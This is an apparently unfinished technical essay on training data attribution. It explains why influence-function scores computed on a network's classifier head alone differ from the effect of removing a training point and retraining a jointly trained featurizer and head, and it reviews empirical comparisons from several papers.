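# Why head-only influence scores do not measure the effect of removing a training point when featurizer and classifier are trained together

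## Background: a featurizer and a classifier trained together, and what leaving out one point means

Training data attribution relates a trained model's behaviour to individual examples in its training set. Its reference quantity is the leave-one-out effect, the difference between a model trained on all the data and one trained again with a single example missing. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace this comparison to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who called it case deletion, and to work in the 1970s on outliers in linear regression.

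A linear regression normally has one best fit, so the result of retraining it without one point doesn't depend on how the retraining is done. A neural network usually has many fits that are about equally good, and its lower layers compute features that also depend on the training data. Retraining it without one point can therefore mean several different procedures, and the measured effect of removing the same point can differ considerably between them.

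### One network in two parts

Kounavis, Dia and Ramazanli (2023), in *On Influence Functions, Classification Influence, Relative Influence, Memorization and Generalization*, cut a network into two pieces in series. The featurizer $F$ turns an input $x$ (an image, say) into a list of numbers $v$, the feature vector. The classifier $C$, which practitioners usually call the head, turns $v$ into a prediction:

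$$\hat y = C(w, v), \qquad v = F(\varphi, x),$$

or $\hat y = C(F(x))$ for short. Here $\varphi$ stands for the featurizer's parameters and $w$ for the head's. The cut can go anywhere, but people mostly put it just below the last layer, so that the head is a single linear layer. That makes the head small next to the rest of the network, though not small in itself. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, count more than 200,000 parameters in the last layer of ResNet50, a standard image network, when it sorts pictures into the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 dataset.

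Training means choosing $\varphi$ and $w$ to make one number small, the average loss over the $n$ training points $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$:

$$R(\varphi, w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i; \varphi, w).$$

The loss $L(z_i; \varphi, w)$ is large when the prediction for $x_i$ is far from the label $y_i$. The gradient of $R$ is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter: how fast $R$ rises if you nudge that parameter and leave the others alone. Gradient descent repeatedly moves all the parameters a small step downhill. By the chain rule, the slopes for the featurizer's parameters pass through the head:

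$$\nabla_{\varphi} L = \left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial \varphi}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial v},$$

and the second factor depends on $w$. So a training point generally pushes on the featurizer as well as on the head, and how it pushes on the featurizer depends on what the head currently does with the features. Take the point away, and the features of every other input can shift a little, including those of a test input that has nothing to do with it.

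At a minimum every slope is zero. Whether a place with zero slopes really is a minimum depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how each slope changes as each parameter moves. With the head's parameters first, it falls into blocks:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} H_{ww} & H_{w\varphi} \\ H_{\varphi w} & H_{\varphi\varphi} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The block $H_{ww}$ is the curvature of the loss when only the head's parameters change, and $H_{\varphi\varphi}$ is the curvature when only the featurizer's parameters change. The off-diagonal block $H_{w\varphi}$ describes how the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's parameters changes as the featurizer's parameters change. It is zero only if the second-order approximation of the loss has no term that involves both sets of parameters.

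Some losses curve upward everywhere, in every direction, by at least some fixed amount. Mathematicians call them strongly convex. Such a loss has exactly one minimum, and any decent optimiser ends up there from any starting point. L2 regularisation is the usual way to get this property for a linear model: it adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, which raises every diagonal entry of the Hessian by $\lambda$ and so bends flat directions upward. (The formulas below count this penalty as part of $L$.)

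The penalty does not guarantee a unique best fit for a network. The smallest example has one featurizer parameter $\varphi$ and one head parameter $w$, with $\hat y = w\varphi x$. Flipping the signs of both parameters changes neither the predictions nor the penalty, so if a best fit is nonzero, there are at least two.

### Joint training and frozen featurizers

Joint training fits $\varphi$ and $w$ together, on the same data, by minimising a single loss $R$. For example, LeCun and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, built a bank cheque reader from several modules, including neural networks that recognise single characters, and trained the whole system by gradient methods against one overall measure of performance. It was used commercially and read several million cheques a day.

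The alternative is to freeze a featurizer that someone else has trained and fit only a head. TensorFlow's *Transfer learning* tutorial does this with a webcam. It loads MobileNet, an image network that already separates the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and removes its top layers. A second, small model takes MobileNet's internal activations as input and outputs probabilities for four commands (up, down, left and right). Only this second model trains on the user's pictures.

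Removing a training example can change only the parameters that the example helped to set. Deleting one webcam picture therefore leaves MobileNet unchanged, because MobileNet was trained without it, but deleting one cheque from the cheque reader's training set can change every parameter in the reader. The two systems could differ in this way even if they had the same architecture.

### The leave-one-out effect in two forms

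Write $\hat\theta = (\hat\varphi, \hat w)$ for the parameters after training on all $n$ points, and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ for the parameters after training without $z_i$. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, who brought this kind of analysis to deep learning, work with two differences. One is the change in the parameters,

$$\Delta\theta_i = \hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta,$$

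and the other is the change in the loss at some test point:

$$\Delta L_i(z_{\text{test}}) = L(z_{\text{test}}; \hat\theta_{-i}) - L(z_{\text{test}}; \hat\theta).$$

If $\Delta L_i$ is positive, the model does worse without $z_i$, so the point was helping. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) subtracts in the other order, so its sign is reversed. When the test point is $z_i$ itself, the loss change is the point's self-influence, which is how much worse the model does on an example when trained without it.

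The change in parameters and the change in test loss can differ greatly, even in a model with a single parameter. Suppose the training labels are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model predicts one constant, fitted by squared error. The best constant is the mean, 4. Without the 10 it is 2, so the parameter change is −2. At a test label of 2, the loss falls from 4 to 0, so including the 10 had made the prediction worse. At a test label of 3, the loss is 1 before and after, so the effect is exactly zero even though the parameter has halved. The self-influence of the 10 is large, because its own loss rises from 36 to 64 when it is left out.

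In a jointly trained network, $\Delta\theta_i$ has a featurizer part $\Delta\varphi_i$ and a head part $\Delta w_i$. The loss change is usually easier to interpret than the parameter change, because quite different parameters can produce identical predictions, as the sign flip above shows.

### Four ways to retrain without the point

This leaves open how to obtain $\hat\theta_{-i}$. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes a lesson from the recent literature that applies here, which is to separate the target quantity from the approximation meant to estimate it. When a featurizer and a head are trained together, at least four procedures could serve as the target.

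1. *Same-seed joint retraining.* Return to the original random initialisation, keep the original order of the data, drop $z_i$, and fit $\varphi$ and $w$ together.
2. *Seed-averaged joint retraining.* Make that comparison for many random seeds and average the differences.
3. *Continued joint retraining*, or a warm start. Begin at the trained parameters $(\hat\varphi, \hat w)$, drop $z_i$, and go on training both parts.
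4. *Head-only retraining.* Keep $\hat\varphi$ as it is, and refit only the head on the feature vectors of the remaining points.

All three kinds of joint retraining let the featurizer change. Head-only retraining does not.

Same-seed retraining comes closest to the everyday meaning of "what did this example do to this model?" Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call this task single-model attribution. When the initialisation and the data order are fixed, the output of training depends only on the data. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, ran such comparisons on GPT2-small, a small language model. They deleted each example from the batch it had occupied, so that batch shrank from 8 examples to 7 and later batches stayed the same. If they had reshuffled the data, the difference between the two models would have mixed the effect of the deletion with that of a new data order.

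The trouble with one seed is that it is one seed. A person who plans to train a fresh model wants to know what the deletion does in general, not what it did on one path through training. Let $f$ be the test loss of a model retrained on a given dataset with a random seed, and $\hat f$ any prediction of $f$ from the dataset alone. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected error into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(f).$$

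No attribution method can account for the variance term, because it comes from the seed and not from the data. Fixing the seed sets it to zero. Averaging over seeds instead makes $\mathbb{E}[f]$ the target. Feldman and Zhang define a point's influence as the difference in the probability of a correct answer between training with and without the point, averaged over the randomness of training.

Averaging over training runs can also hide part of a point's effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training as drawing a model from a distribution, and argue that deleting a point changes the whole distribution. In a one-dimensional regression, they found a training point whose removal moved the average prediction only modestly but sharply widened the spread between runs. A different point had the largest effect on the average.

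Continued retraining takes less compute than retraining from the initialisation, and for a strongly convex loss both reach the same result because there is only one minimum. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explain why the two can give different results for networks. A network with more parameters than training points has many global minima, and the one that training reaches depends on where it starts. For a quadratic loss, gradient descent reaches the minimum nearest its starting point.

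Suppose the network fits every training point with zero loss and there is no regularisation. The trained parameters then also give zero loss on the $n-1$ points left after removing one, so the gradient is already zero and continued retraining does not change the parameters. By this measure, no training point has any effect. Yet a new network trained from a cold start without a mislabelled example may well give that example a different label, because only a warm start preserves what the original model memorised.

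Models that have not finished training have the opposite problem, because retraining from a warm start changes them even if no point is removed. A convolutional network that Koh and Liang used to check their estimates had not converged after 500,000 steps, and another 500,000 on the full data lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The difference between a model trained further without a point and the model it started from therefore includes some of the change due to the extra training.

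Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, correct for it by continuing training twice, once on the full data and once without the point, and comparing the results, averaged over random data orders. Their method is for people who have downloaded a finished model and cannot retrain it from scratch. They state explicitly that it measures the model's sensitivity to a point, not the point's contribution to producing the model.

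That leaves head-only retraining, which solves

$$\hat w^{\text{head}}_{-i} = \arg\min_{w} \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} L(z_j; \hat\varphi, w).$$

With the featurizer $\hat\varphi$ fixed, refitting a linear head with a standard loss and L2 regularisation is a strongly convex problem, so it has a unique solution that doesn't depend on the seed or starting point. Refitting only the head is also fast. Feldman and Zhang trained ResNet50 once on all of CIFAR-100, stored its feature vectors, and then fitted new linear heads on random subsets, which cut the training time by a factor of 720.

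But $\hat\varphi$ was trained on data that included $z_i$. Dropping the point's own term from the sum does not remove its effect on the featurizer, which still shapes the features of all the other points. In the webcam controller, the user's pictures trained only the head, so head-only retraining is the same as leave-one-out retraining. In the cheque reader, head-only retraining removes the example from the head's training but not from the featurizer's.

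### Why people want the number, and why they rarely compute it

One use of influence estimates is to trace a bad prediction to the training data that caused it. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, using 20,000 records with 127 features each. They first removed most of the children from the training data, so that three of the four who remained were readmissions. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was not clear from the model's coefficients, since 14 features had larger ones than the indicator for being a child. But when Koh and Liang estimated how much each training patient influenced the prediction for one misclassified child, the four training children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient.

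Influence scores can also help find wrong labels. In a spam dataset of 4,147 training emails, Koh and Liang flipped a random tenth of the labels and ranked the emails by estimated self-influence. A wrong label gets little support from the rest of the data, so the model's loss on that email should jump when the email is removed from training. Checking emails in this order repaired the dataset faster than checking them by highest training loss or at random. Both demonstrations used logistic regression on fixed inputs, with no featurizer to retrain, so they are weak evidence about the jointly trained case.

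People now want the same thing from large language models. Li and colleagues searched for fine-tuning examples with high estimated influence in OLMo-3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and found one in which the assistant adds a disclaimer and then complies with a harmful request. This example ranked first for many sensitive queries whose wording did not resemble it. They suggest replacing such responses with refusals and retesting the affected queries.

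Computing exact leave-one-out effects for a whole training set of $n$ points takes $n+1$ training runs if training has no randomness. If it does, the runs must be repeated over many seeds. Estimating each effect with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $n/\sigma^2$ runs, and Feldman and Zhang put this in the millions for 50,000 examples and $\sigma = 0.1$.

In their GPT2-small experiment, Li and colleagues used only 1,024 training sequences and tested just 50 of them, with 50 seeds, which took 2,550 training runs. Testing all 1,024 the same way would have taken 51,250 runs, even though the model and dataset are both tiny by current standards.

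The standard way to estimate the effect of removing a training point without retraining is the influence function, a first-order formula that needs only gradients and the inverse Hessian at the trained parameters. Even this takes a lot of computation for a large network, so people often apply the formula to the head alone and treat the featurizer as fixed. When the featurizer and head were trained together, how far can this head-only score be from the effect of removing the point and retraining both? If the score does not measure that effect, what does it measure, and when is the difference small enough to ignore?

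## The influence function of the whole network, and how far it is from retraining

Removing a training point is an all-or-nothing change, so you can't differentiate with respect to it. The influence function instead gives the point an adjustable weight, computes how fast the trained parameters change with that weight, and extrapolates linearly to the weight at which the point is removed.

### The formula and its assumptions

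Koh and Liang give the standard derivation. Add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to the loss on $z_i$ and minimise again:

$$\hat\theta_{\epsilon} = \arg\min_{\theta}\,\big\{R(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_i;\theta)\big\}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0$ this is ordinary training. With $\epsilon = -\frac{1}{n}$ the extra term cancels the point's term in the average and leaves $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\neq i}L(z_j;\theta)$. Dividing by $n$ instead of $n-1$ doesn't move the minimum, so $\hat\theta_{-1/n}$ is the leave-one-out solution $\hat\theta_{-i}$. This step assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training finds it. If there are several, the minimum you follow as $\epsilon$ changes may not be the one that retraining reaches.

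At a minimum all the slopes are zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_{\epsilon}) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z_i;\hat\theta_{\epsilon}) = 0.$$

For the trained model itself ($\epsilon = 0$), this is true only if training has converged. Now differentiate the equation with respect to $\epsilon$, remembering that $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ also depends on $\epsilon$:

$$\big[\nabla^2 R(\hat\theta_{\epsilon}) + \epsilon\,\nabla^2 L(z_i;\hat\theta_{\epsilon})\big]\frac{d\hat\theta_{\epsilon}}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z_i;\hat\theta_{\epsilon}) = 0.$$

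Here the loss must have second derivatives. At $\epsilon = 0$ the bracket is just the Hessian $H$. Write $g_i$ for the gradient $\nabla L(z_i;\hat\theta)$, and solve:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_{\epsilon}}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}g_i.$$

The influence function formula requires an invertible Hessian $H$. If the loss is flat along some direction, $H$ has a zero eigenvalue and cannot be inverted. Derivations often assume a strongly convex loss because it rules this out and has a single minimum.

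Finally, take the straight line from $\epsilon = 0$ to $\epsilon = -\frac1n$, and use the chain rule to turn the parameter change into a change in test loss:

$$\Delta\theta_i \approx \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g_i, \qquad \Delta L_i(z_{\text{test}}) \approx \mathcal{I}(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = \frac{1}{n}\,g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_i.$$

The last assumption is that removal is a small enough change for both straight lines to be accurate.

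From here on, scores follow the sign convention of $\Delta L_i$, where positive means that removal raises the test loss. Published formulas differ in their sign convention. Koh and Liang's score, $-g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$, is the derivative of the test loss with respect to added weight on training point $i$, and they multiply it by $-\frac1n$ to predict the effect of removal.

The constant predictor with training labels 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows how much error the linear approximations can introduce. Its trained value is 4, its Hessian is 2, and the gradient of the loss on the label 10 is $2(4-10) = -12$. The formula estimates that removing the 10 changes the parameter by $\frac14\cdot\frac12\cdot(-12) = -1.5$, and the true change is −2. For a test label of 2, it predicts that the loss will fall by 6, but the loss falls by 4. For a test label of 3, it predicts a fall of 3, but the loss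 doesn't change. The estimated self-influence of the 10 is 18, and the true value is 28. These errors are large, but the example removes a quarter of the data. In this model the true parameter change is always $\frac{n}{n-1}$ times the estimate, so with 10,000 points the estimated and true changes agree to about one part in 10,000.

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues prove in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that the influence formula doesn't need convexity. If the gradient is zero at the trained parameters and the Hessian is invertible there, then the slightly reweighted loss has a stationary point nearby, and the same formula gives the direction to it. But retraining isn't guaranteed to reach that stationary point.

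The influence formula can be inaccurate when the loss lacks a second derivative at some points. Koh and Liang tried it on a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss consists of two straight lines joined at a corner. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the corner and does not reflect how near the corner is, so the formula greatly overestimated the effects of removal. When they computed the scores with a slightly rounded corner, the correlation with the effects measured by retraining was 0.95. Networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative inputs with zero, have the same kind of corners.

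### Damping

With $p$ parameters, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. So people approximate the product $H^{-1}g_{\text{test}}$ with an iterative solver, such as conjugate gradients or the sampling method LiSSA, which only multiplies the Hessian by vectors. The same product works for every training point, because each point's score is the dot product of this vector with the point's gradient.

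A network's Hessian often has zero or negative eigenvalues, and then its inverse doesn't exist or is useless. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$ for some small $\lambda$. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $h$, the damped formula divides by $h+\lambda$ instead of $h$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, damping barely changes the estimated movement where $h = 10$, but shrinks it about a hundredfold where $h = 0.0001$. As $\lambda$ grows very large, the curvature stops affecting the score, which becomes proportional to the dot product of the two gradients.

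Sometimes the damping would have to be very large. In Schioppa and colleagues' experiments with ResNet image networks, the most negative eigenvalue was about −5, while regularisation was of the order of $10^{-4}$. A common solution is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which leaves out the terms that come from the curvature of the network's outputs. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in those outputs, but it can have zero eigenvalues, so people usually damp it as well.

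### Measuring agreement with retraining

To check a score, you pick some training points, retrain without each one, and compare the actual changes in test loss with the predicted changes. Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs lie to a straight line. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it depends only on whether the score puts the points in the right order. Both run from −1 to 1. Neither is affected by scale, so a score that is exactly ten times the actual change for every point still has a correlation of 1. One or two extreme points can make the Pearson correlation high or negative even when the rest show no pattern.

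The linear datamodeling score (LDS) evaluates influence scores by removing groups of training points instead of single points. We retrain on each of $M$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training data and average the test loss over seeds. For each subset, we predict the change in test loss by summing the scores of the points left out, $\sum_{i\notin S_m}\mathcal{I}(z_i,z_{\text{test}})$. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the $M$ predictions and the $M$ measured changes. Removing many points has a larger effect than removing one, so it is easier to measure. Errors in the individual scores can also cancel in the sum, so a good LDS doesn't prove that any single score is close to its leave-one-out effect.

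### The early tests

Koh and Liang tested influence functions on logistic regression, using all ten digits of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters. For a misclassified test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest influence scores, positive or negative, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in the test image's loss closely matched the actual changes. The training loss was strongly convex and they had trained to convergence, so nearly every assumption behind the method held.

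Their network test used the unconverged convolutional network from the background section, with 2,616 parameters and a tenth of MNIST as training data. They damped its Hessian with $\lambda = 0.01$. For the 100 most influential training images, the Pearson correlation was 0.86, which for years was the main evidence that influence functions work on networks. But the retraining was a warm start that ran for 30,000 more steps from the trained parameters, after 500,000 in the original run. The correlation therefore applies only to continued training and to the highest-scoring images.

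Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the comparison on larger networks. (Their formula for the effect of removal, the upweighting score divided by $n$, is missing a minus sign.) They began with networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, trained on the Iris flower measurements. With one hidden layer of 5 units, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (L2 regularisation) and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layers from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making the network deeper also lowered it. Because the Hessian was exact, solver error can't explain these drops.

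For the image networks, they took the 40 training images with the highest scores for a given test image and retrained the network without each one in turn, again from a warm start. The table gives the Pearson correlation followed by the Spearman correlation, and all results are with weight decay. LeNet is the oldest and shallowest of the standard architectures in the table, and ResNet50 is the deepest. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes.

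| Network | MNIST, test image with highest loss | MNIST, test image with median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.95 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 / 0.51 | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.45 / 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 / 0.44 | 0.29 / 0.18 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 / 0.26 | 0.28 / 0.22 | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.49 / 0.41 |
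| ResNet18 | 0.49 / 0.26 | 0.39 / 0.35 | 0.64 / 0.42 | 0.25 / 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 / 0.22 | 0.29 / 0.19 | 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.24 / 0.09 |

I wouldn't read much into small differences here, since a correlation near zero from 40 points has a standard error of about 0.16, but the overall fall from the small CNN to ResNet50 is much larger. Weight decay doesn't reliably help either. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 did better without it (0.72 and 0.69) than with it.

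Two further results from Basu and colleagues make the 0.86 look less general. On the small MNIST network, agreement was good for the top-scoring training images but dropped sharply for images at the 30th percentile of scores. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images and a ResNet-50, both correlations were below 0.15. Retraining accounted for some of the low correlation on ImageNet. Two more passes over the full data, with nothing removed, changed the loss on one test image by 0.679, which could easily exceed the effect of deleting a single image.

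### Five sources of mismatch

Bae and colleagues divide the difference between the influence score and retraining into five parts. They start with leave-one-out retraining and change it one step at a time until it becomes the calculation people run in practice.

Leave-one-out retraining minimises $R(\theta) - \frac1n L(z_i;\theta)$ from a fresh initialisation. Starting the same minimisation at the trained parameters $\hat\theta$ can lead to a different minimum, and the difference between the two minima is the *warm-start gap*. The influence formula describes the neighbourhood of $\hat\theta$, so it is much more closely related to the warm start than to retraining from a fresh initialisation.

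The *proximity gap* comes from damping. Adding $\lambda I$ to the Hessian gives the same linear estimate as adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \hat\theta\rVert^2$ to the objective. That term penalises moving away from the trained parameters, so the damped score estimates the effect of retraining with this penalty.

An unfinished model also moves when training simply continues. The formula doesn't include that movement, and the resulting difference is the *non-convergence gap*. To take the movement out of the retraining as well, Bae and colleagues replace the training loss with a function that already has its minimum at $\hat\theta$. Write $\hat y_j(\theta)$ for the network's output on $x_j$ and $\ell(\hat y, y_j)$ for the loss as a function of that output. The replacement uses the Bregman divergence, which is the loss minus its tangent at the current output:

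$$D_j(\hat y, \hat y') = \ell(\hat y, y_j) - \ell(\hat y', y_j) - \nabla \ell(\hat y', y_j)^{\top}(\hat y - \hat y').$$

With squared error this simplifies to $(\hat y - \hat y')^2$, as if the training labels were the model's own predictions. All three changes together give the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF:

$$\hat\theta^{\,\text{PBRF}}_{-i} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j\big(\hat y_j(\theta), \hat y_j(\hat\theta)\big) - \frac1n L(z_i;\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2.$$

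The first term keeps the predictions on the training data near their current values, the second increases the loss on $z_i$, and the third keeps the parameters near their current values. So the PBRF is the result of making the trained model fit $z_i$ less well while changing everything else as little as possible.

Two differences remain between the PBRF and the computed score. *Linearisation error* comes from the linear approximations, and *solver error* comes from multiplying by the inverse matrix only approximately.

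Bae and colleagues measured the five parts on models ranging from logistic regression to a two-layer transformer, a small language model. For each they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the models' outputs on the training data. In the networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the mismatch. Linearisation and solver error were at least ten times smaller in most of them. Their correlations on a tenth of MNIST, Pearson then Spearman, compare the score's predicted change in test loss with three measured ones:

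| Score compared with | MLP | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | −0.55 / 0.01 | −0.19 / 0.12 | −0.16 / −0.08 | 0.45 / −0.07 | 0.09 / −0.06 |
| Retraining from a warm start | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.25 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.02 / 0.09 |
| PBRF | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.76 |

An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network of fully connected layers. Its −0.55 probably comes from a few extreme deletions rather than a reversed sign, since the Spearman correlation beside it is 0.01. In another comparison, Bae and colleagues found that influence scores for an MLP had a Pearson correlation of 0.03 with leave-one-out retraining and 0.97 with the PBRF. For logistic regression, the correlation with retraining was 0.999. The score therefore seems to have had essentially no relation to retraining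 from scratch for these networks.

Koh and Liang got 0.86 from a warm start, much higher than these warm-start figures, probably in part because of which points they removed. They removed the images with the highest scores, whereas Bae and colleagues removed random ones, most of which have tiny effects that other differences between runs can hide. Bae and colleagues also point out that strong regularisation and long training, which earlier tests relied on, shrink the warm-start and non-convergence gaps. That may be why Basu and colleagues got similar correlations whether they retrained from scratch or from a warm start. Bae and colleagues disagree with Basu and colleagues about depth, having found no strong relationship between depth and the size of the gaps.

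Increasing the damping $\lambda$ makes the solver and the linear approximation more accurate, but it widens the proximity gap. So changing $\lambda$ changes both the quantity you are estimating and how accurately you estimate it. Koh and Liang reported that LiSSA gave more accurate results than conjugate gradients. Bae and colleagues traced the difference to the software, which used different damping strengths for the two solvers.

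The high correlation with the PBRF shows that the score accurately estimates a well-defined quantity, and that the low correlations with retraining aren't mainly due to errors in computing the score. Bae and colleagues add that the PBRF is good enough for many uses of influence scores, such as finding mislabelled examples. Wei and colleagues object that the PBRF's unusual objective is tailored to be close to influence functions, and I think that is fair. A high correlation with the PBRF is no evidence about what would have happened if the point had never been in the training set.

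### Further training as the target

Wei and colleagues prefer a more ordinary target, their paired runs of continued training with and without the point. They show that a range of gradient-based scores are approximations to it. Their derivation also covers models that have not converged, for which the parameter change gains an extra term:

$$\frac1n\,(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\Big(g_i + \nabla^2 L(z_i;\hat\theta)\,\widehat{\Delta\theta}\Big).$$

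Here $\widehat{\Delta\theta}$ is the estimated change in the parameters if training continued on the full data. It is zero for a converged model, and the formula then reduces to the usual one with damping. Existing methods drop the term even when the model has not converged.

They tested eight such methods on small networks for tabular data, an image network and BERT, a language model. They compared the scores with the effects of further training using cosine similarity, which resembles Pearson correlation but doesn't subtract the averages. For plain gradient dot products, the similarity often started high and fell as training went on. For influence functions, it was steadier but never reached the dot products' best values. All the similarities were much lower on the image and text models. The whole-network score is therefore often a mediocre estimate even of the effect of further training,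 a target that suits it better than retraining from scratch.

Schioppa and colleagues explain why influence estimates should agree less with retraining as training goes on. If two training runs differ only by a slight change in the weight of one point, each step starts from slightly different parameters, so the difference can compound. Their upper bound on the distance between the runs grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. Once the runs are far apart, the difference is no longer linear in the change of weight, even if training is deterministic. They conclude that influence functions can predict the result of a limited number of fine-tuning steps, but in general not the result of retraining. In their experiments, a few steps on influential examples were enough to correct wrong predictions, and this use doesn't depend on leave-one-out accuracy.

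### Noise in the leave-one-out effect

The correlations may also be low because the measured effects are mostly noise. Suppose the true effects of different points have a standard deviation of $\tau$, and each measurement adds independent noise with a standard deviation of $s$. A perfect score would then have an expected correlation of roughly $\tau/\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}$ with the measurements, which is about 0.32 when $s = 3\tau$.

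Under the heading "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy", Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that deleting one example from a big dataset changes the distribution of trained models only slightly, so you need many runs to see the change. Suppose the deletion shifts the average test loss by a twentieth of the standard deviation between runs. To measure that shift with a standard error of half its size, you would need 3,200 independent runs with the point and another 3,200 without it.

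Fixing the random seed doesn't necessarily help. As Mlodozeniec and colleagues explain, training can be chaotic enough for a tiny change in the data to send it to a different region of parameter space. With a fixed batch size, deleting an example can also shift the later examples to different steps. They propose to define influence as a difference between distributions:

$$\text{DistInf}(z_i) = \Delta\big(\mu_{\mathcal D}\,\big\Vert\,\mu_{\mathcal D\setminus z_i}\big),$$

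where $\mu_{\mathcal D}$ is the distribution of some measurement, such as the loss on a test point, over training runs on the dataset $\mathcal D$. The comparison $\Delta$ can be the difference in means, the difference in variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far you would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. With the difference in means, this is the seed-averaged joint retraining of the background section, apart from the sign. The LDS tests the same average effect, only for groups of points.

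They also give a new justification for the formula. Differentiating through every step of training gives the exact sensitivity of the final parameters to a point's weight for that run. They prove, without assuming a convex loss, that under certain conditions this sensitivity converges to the influence function plus a component along directions in which the loss is flat. In a regression on concrete strength, the correlation between the two sets of predictions reached about 0.9 late in training. So you could train many models on the full data, shift each model's parameters by $\frac1n H^{-1}g_i$, and treat the results as approximate samples of models trained without the point.

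This result rests on different conditions from that of Schioppa and colleagues, which it seems to contradict. Mlodozeniec and colleagues let the learning rate decay towards zero, and assume that the parameters and their sensitivity stay bounded and that training settles into a minimum. Schioppa and colleagues found that, with a constant learning rate, the sensitivity grew faster than linearly with the number of steps. Which result fits a given model better depends on how it was trained. Even an exact sensitivity is just a slope, so it accurately predicts the effect of removing the point entirely only if the straight-line approximation holds as far as $\epsilon = -\frac1n$.

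Noise can't account for the whole mismatch, because damping and early stopping change the target systematically. Averaging over seeds doesn't remove that difference.

### Removing groups of text from a language model's training data

For language models, leave-one-out tests usually take too much computation, so researchers remove whole groups of examples. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed all the training sentences they could find with a given property, such as a grammatical construction or the two names in a fact ("Warsaw" and "Poland"). They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with and without those sentences. Then they kept the test questions that the model trained with the sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong, and checked whether influence scores ranked the removed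 sentences highly.

With the 5.6-billion-token model, for "there are" constructions with quantifiers ("There are few cars"), up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the property, but for reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") at most 30% did. BM25, a keyword search with no access to the model, found the reflexives perfectly. For facts, the best figures were 35% with one training corpus and 26% with the other. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still related to the question. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two names.

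This is decent evidence that the rankings pick up relevant data, but weak evidence about the size of any removal effect. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled the gradients to unit length, so their scores don't predict a change in loss. They also used only one seed and never removed a single sentence on its own. Removing the sentences that support a fact lowered accuracy surprisingly little, by 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points on the facts that each corpus supported. A sentence can state a fact outright and still have almost no leave-one-out effect if the model can learn the fact from other text.

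All the scores so far use gradients from more than the final classifier. Write $\mathcal{I}^{\text{head}}$ for the score that you get from the same formula with the head's parameters alone. Its error as an estimate of joint retraining is then a sum of two differences:

$$\Delta L_i - \mathcal{I}^{\text{head}} = \big(\Delta L_i - \mathcal{I}\big) + \big(\mathcal{I} - \mathcal{I}^{\text{head}}\big).$$

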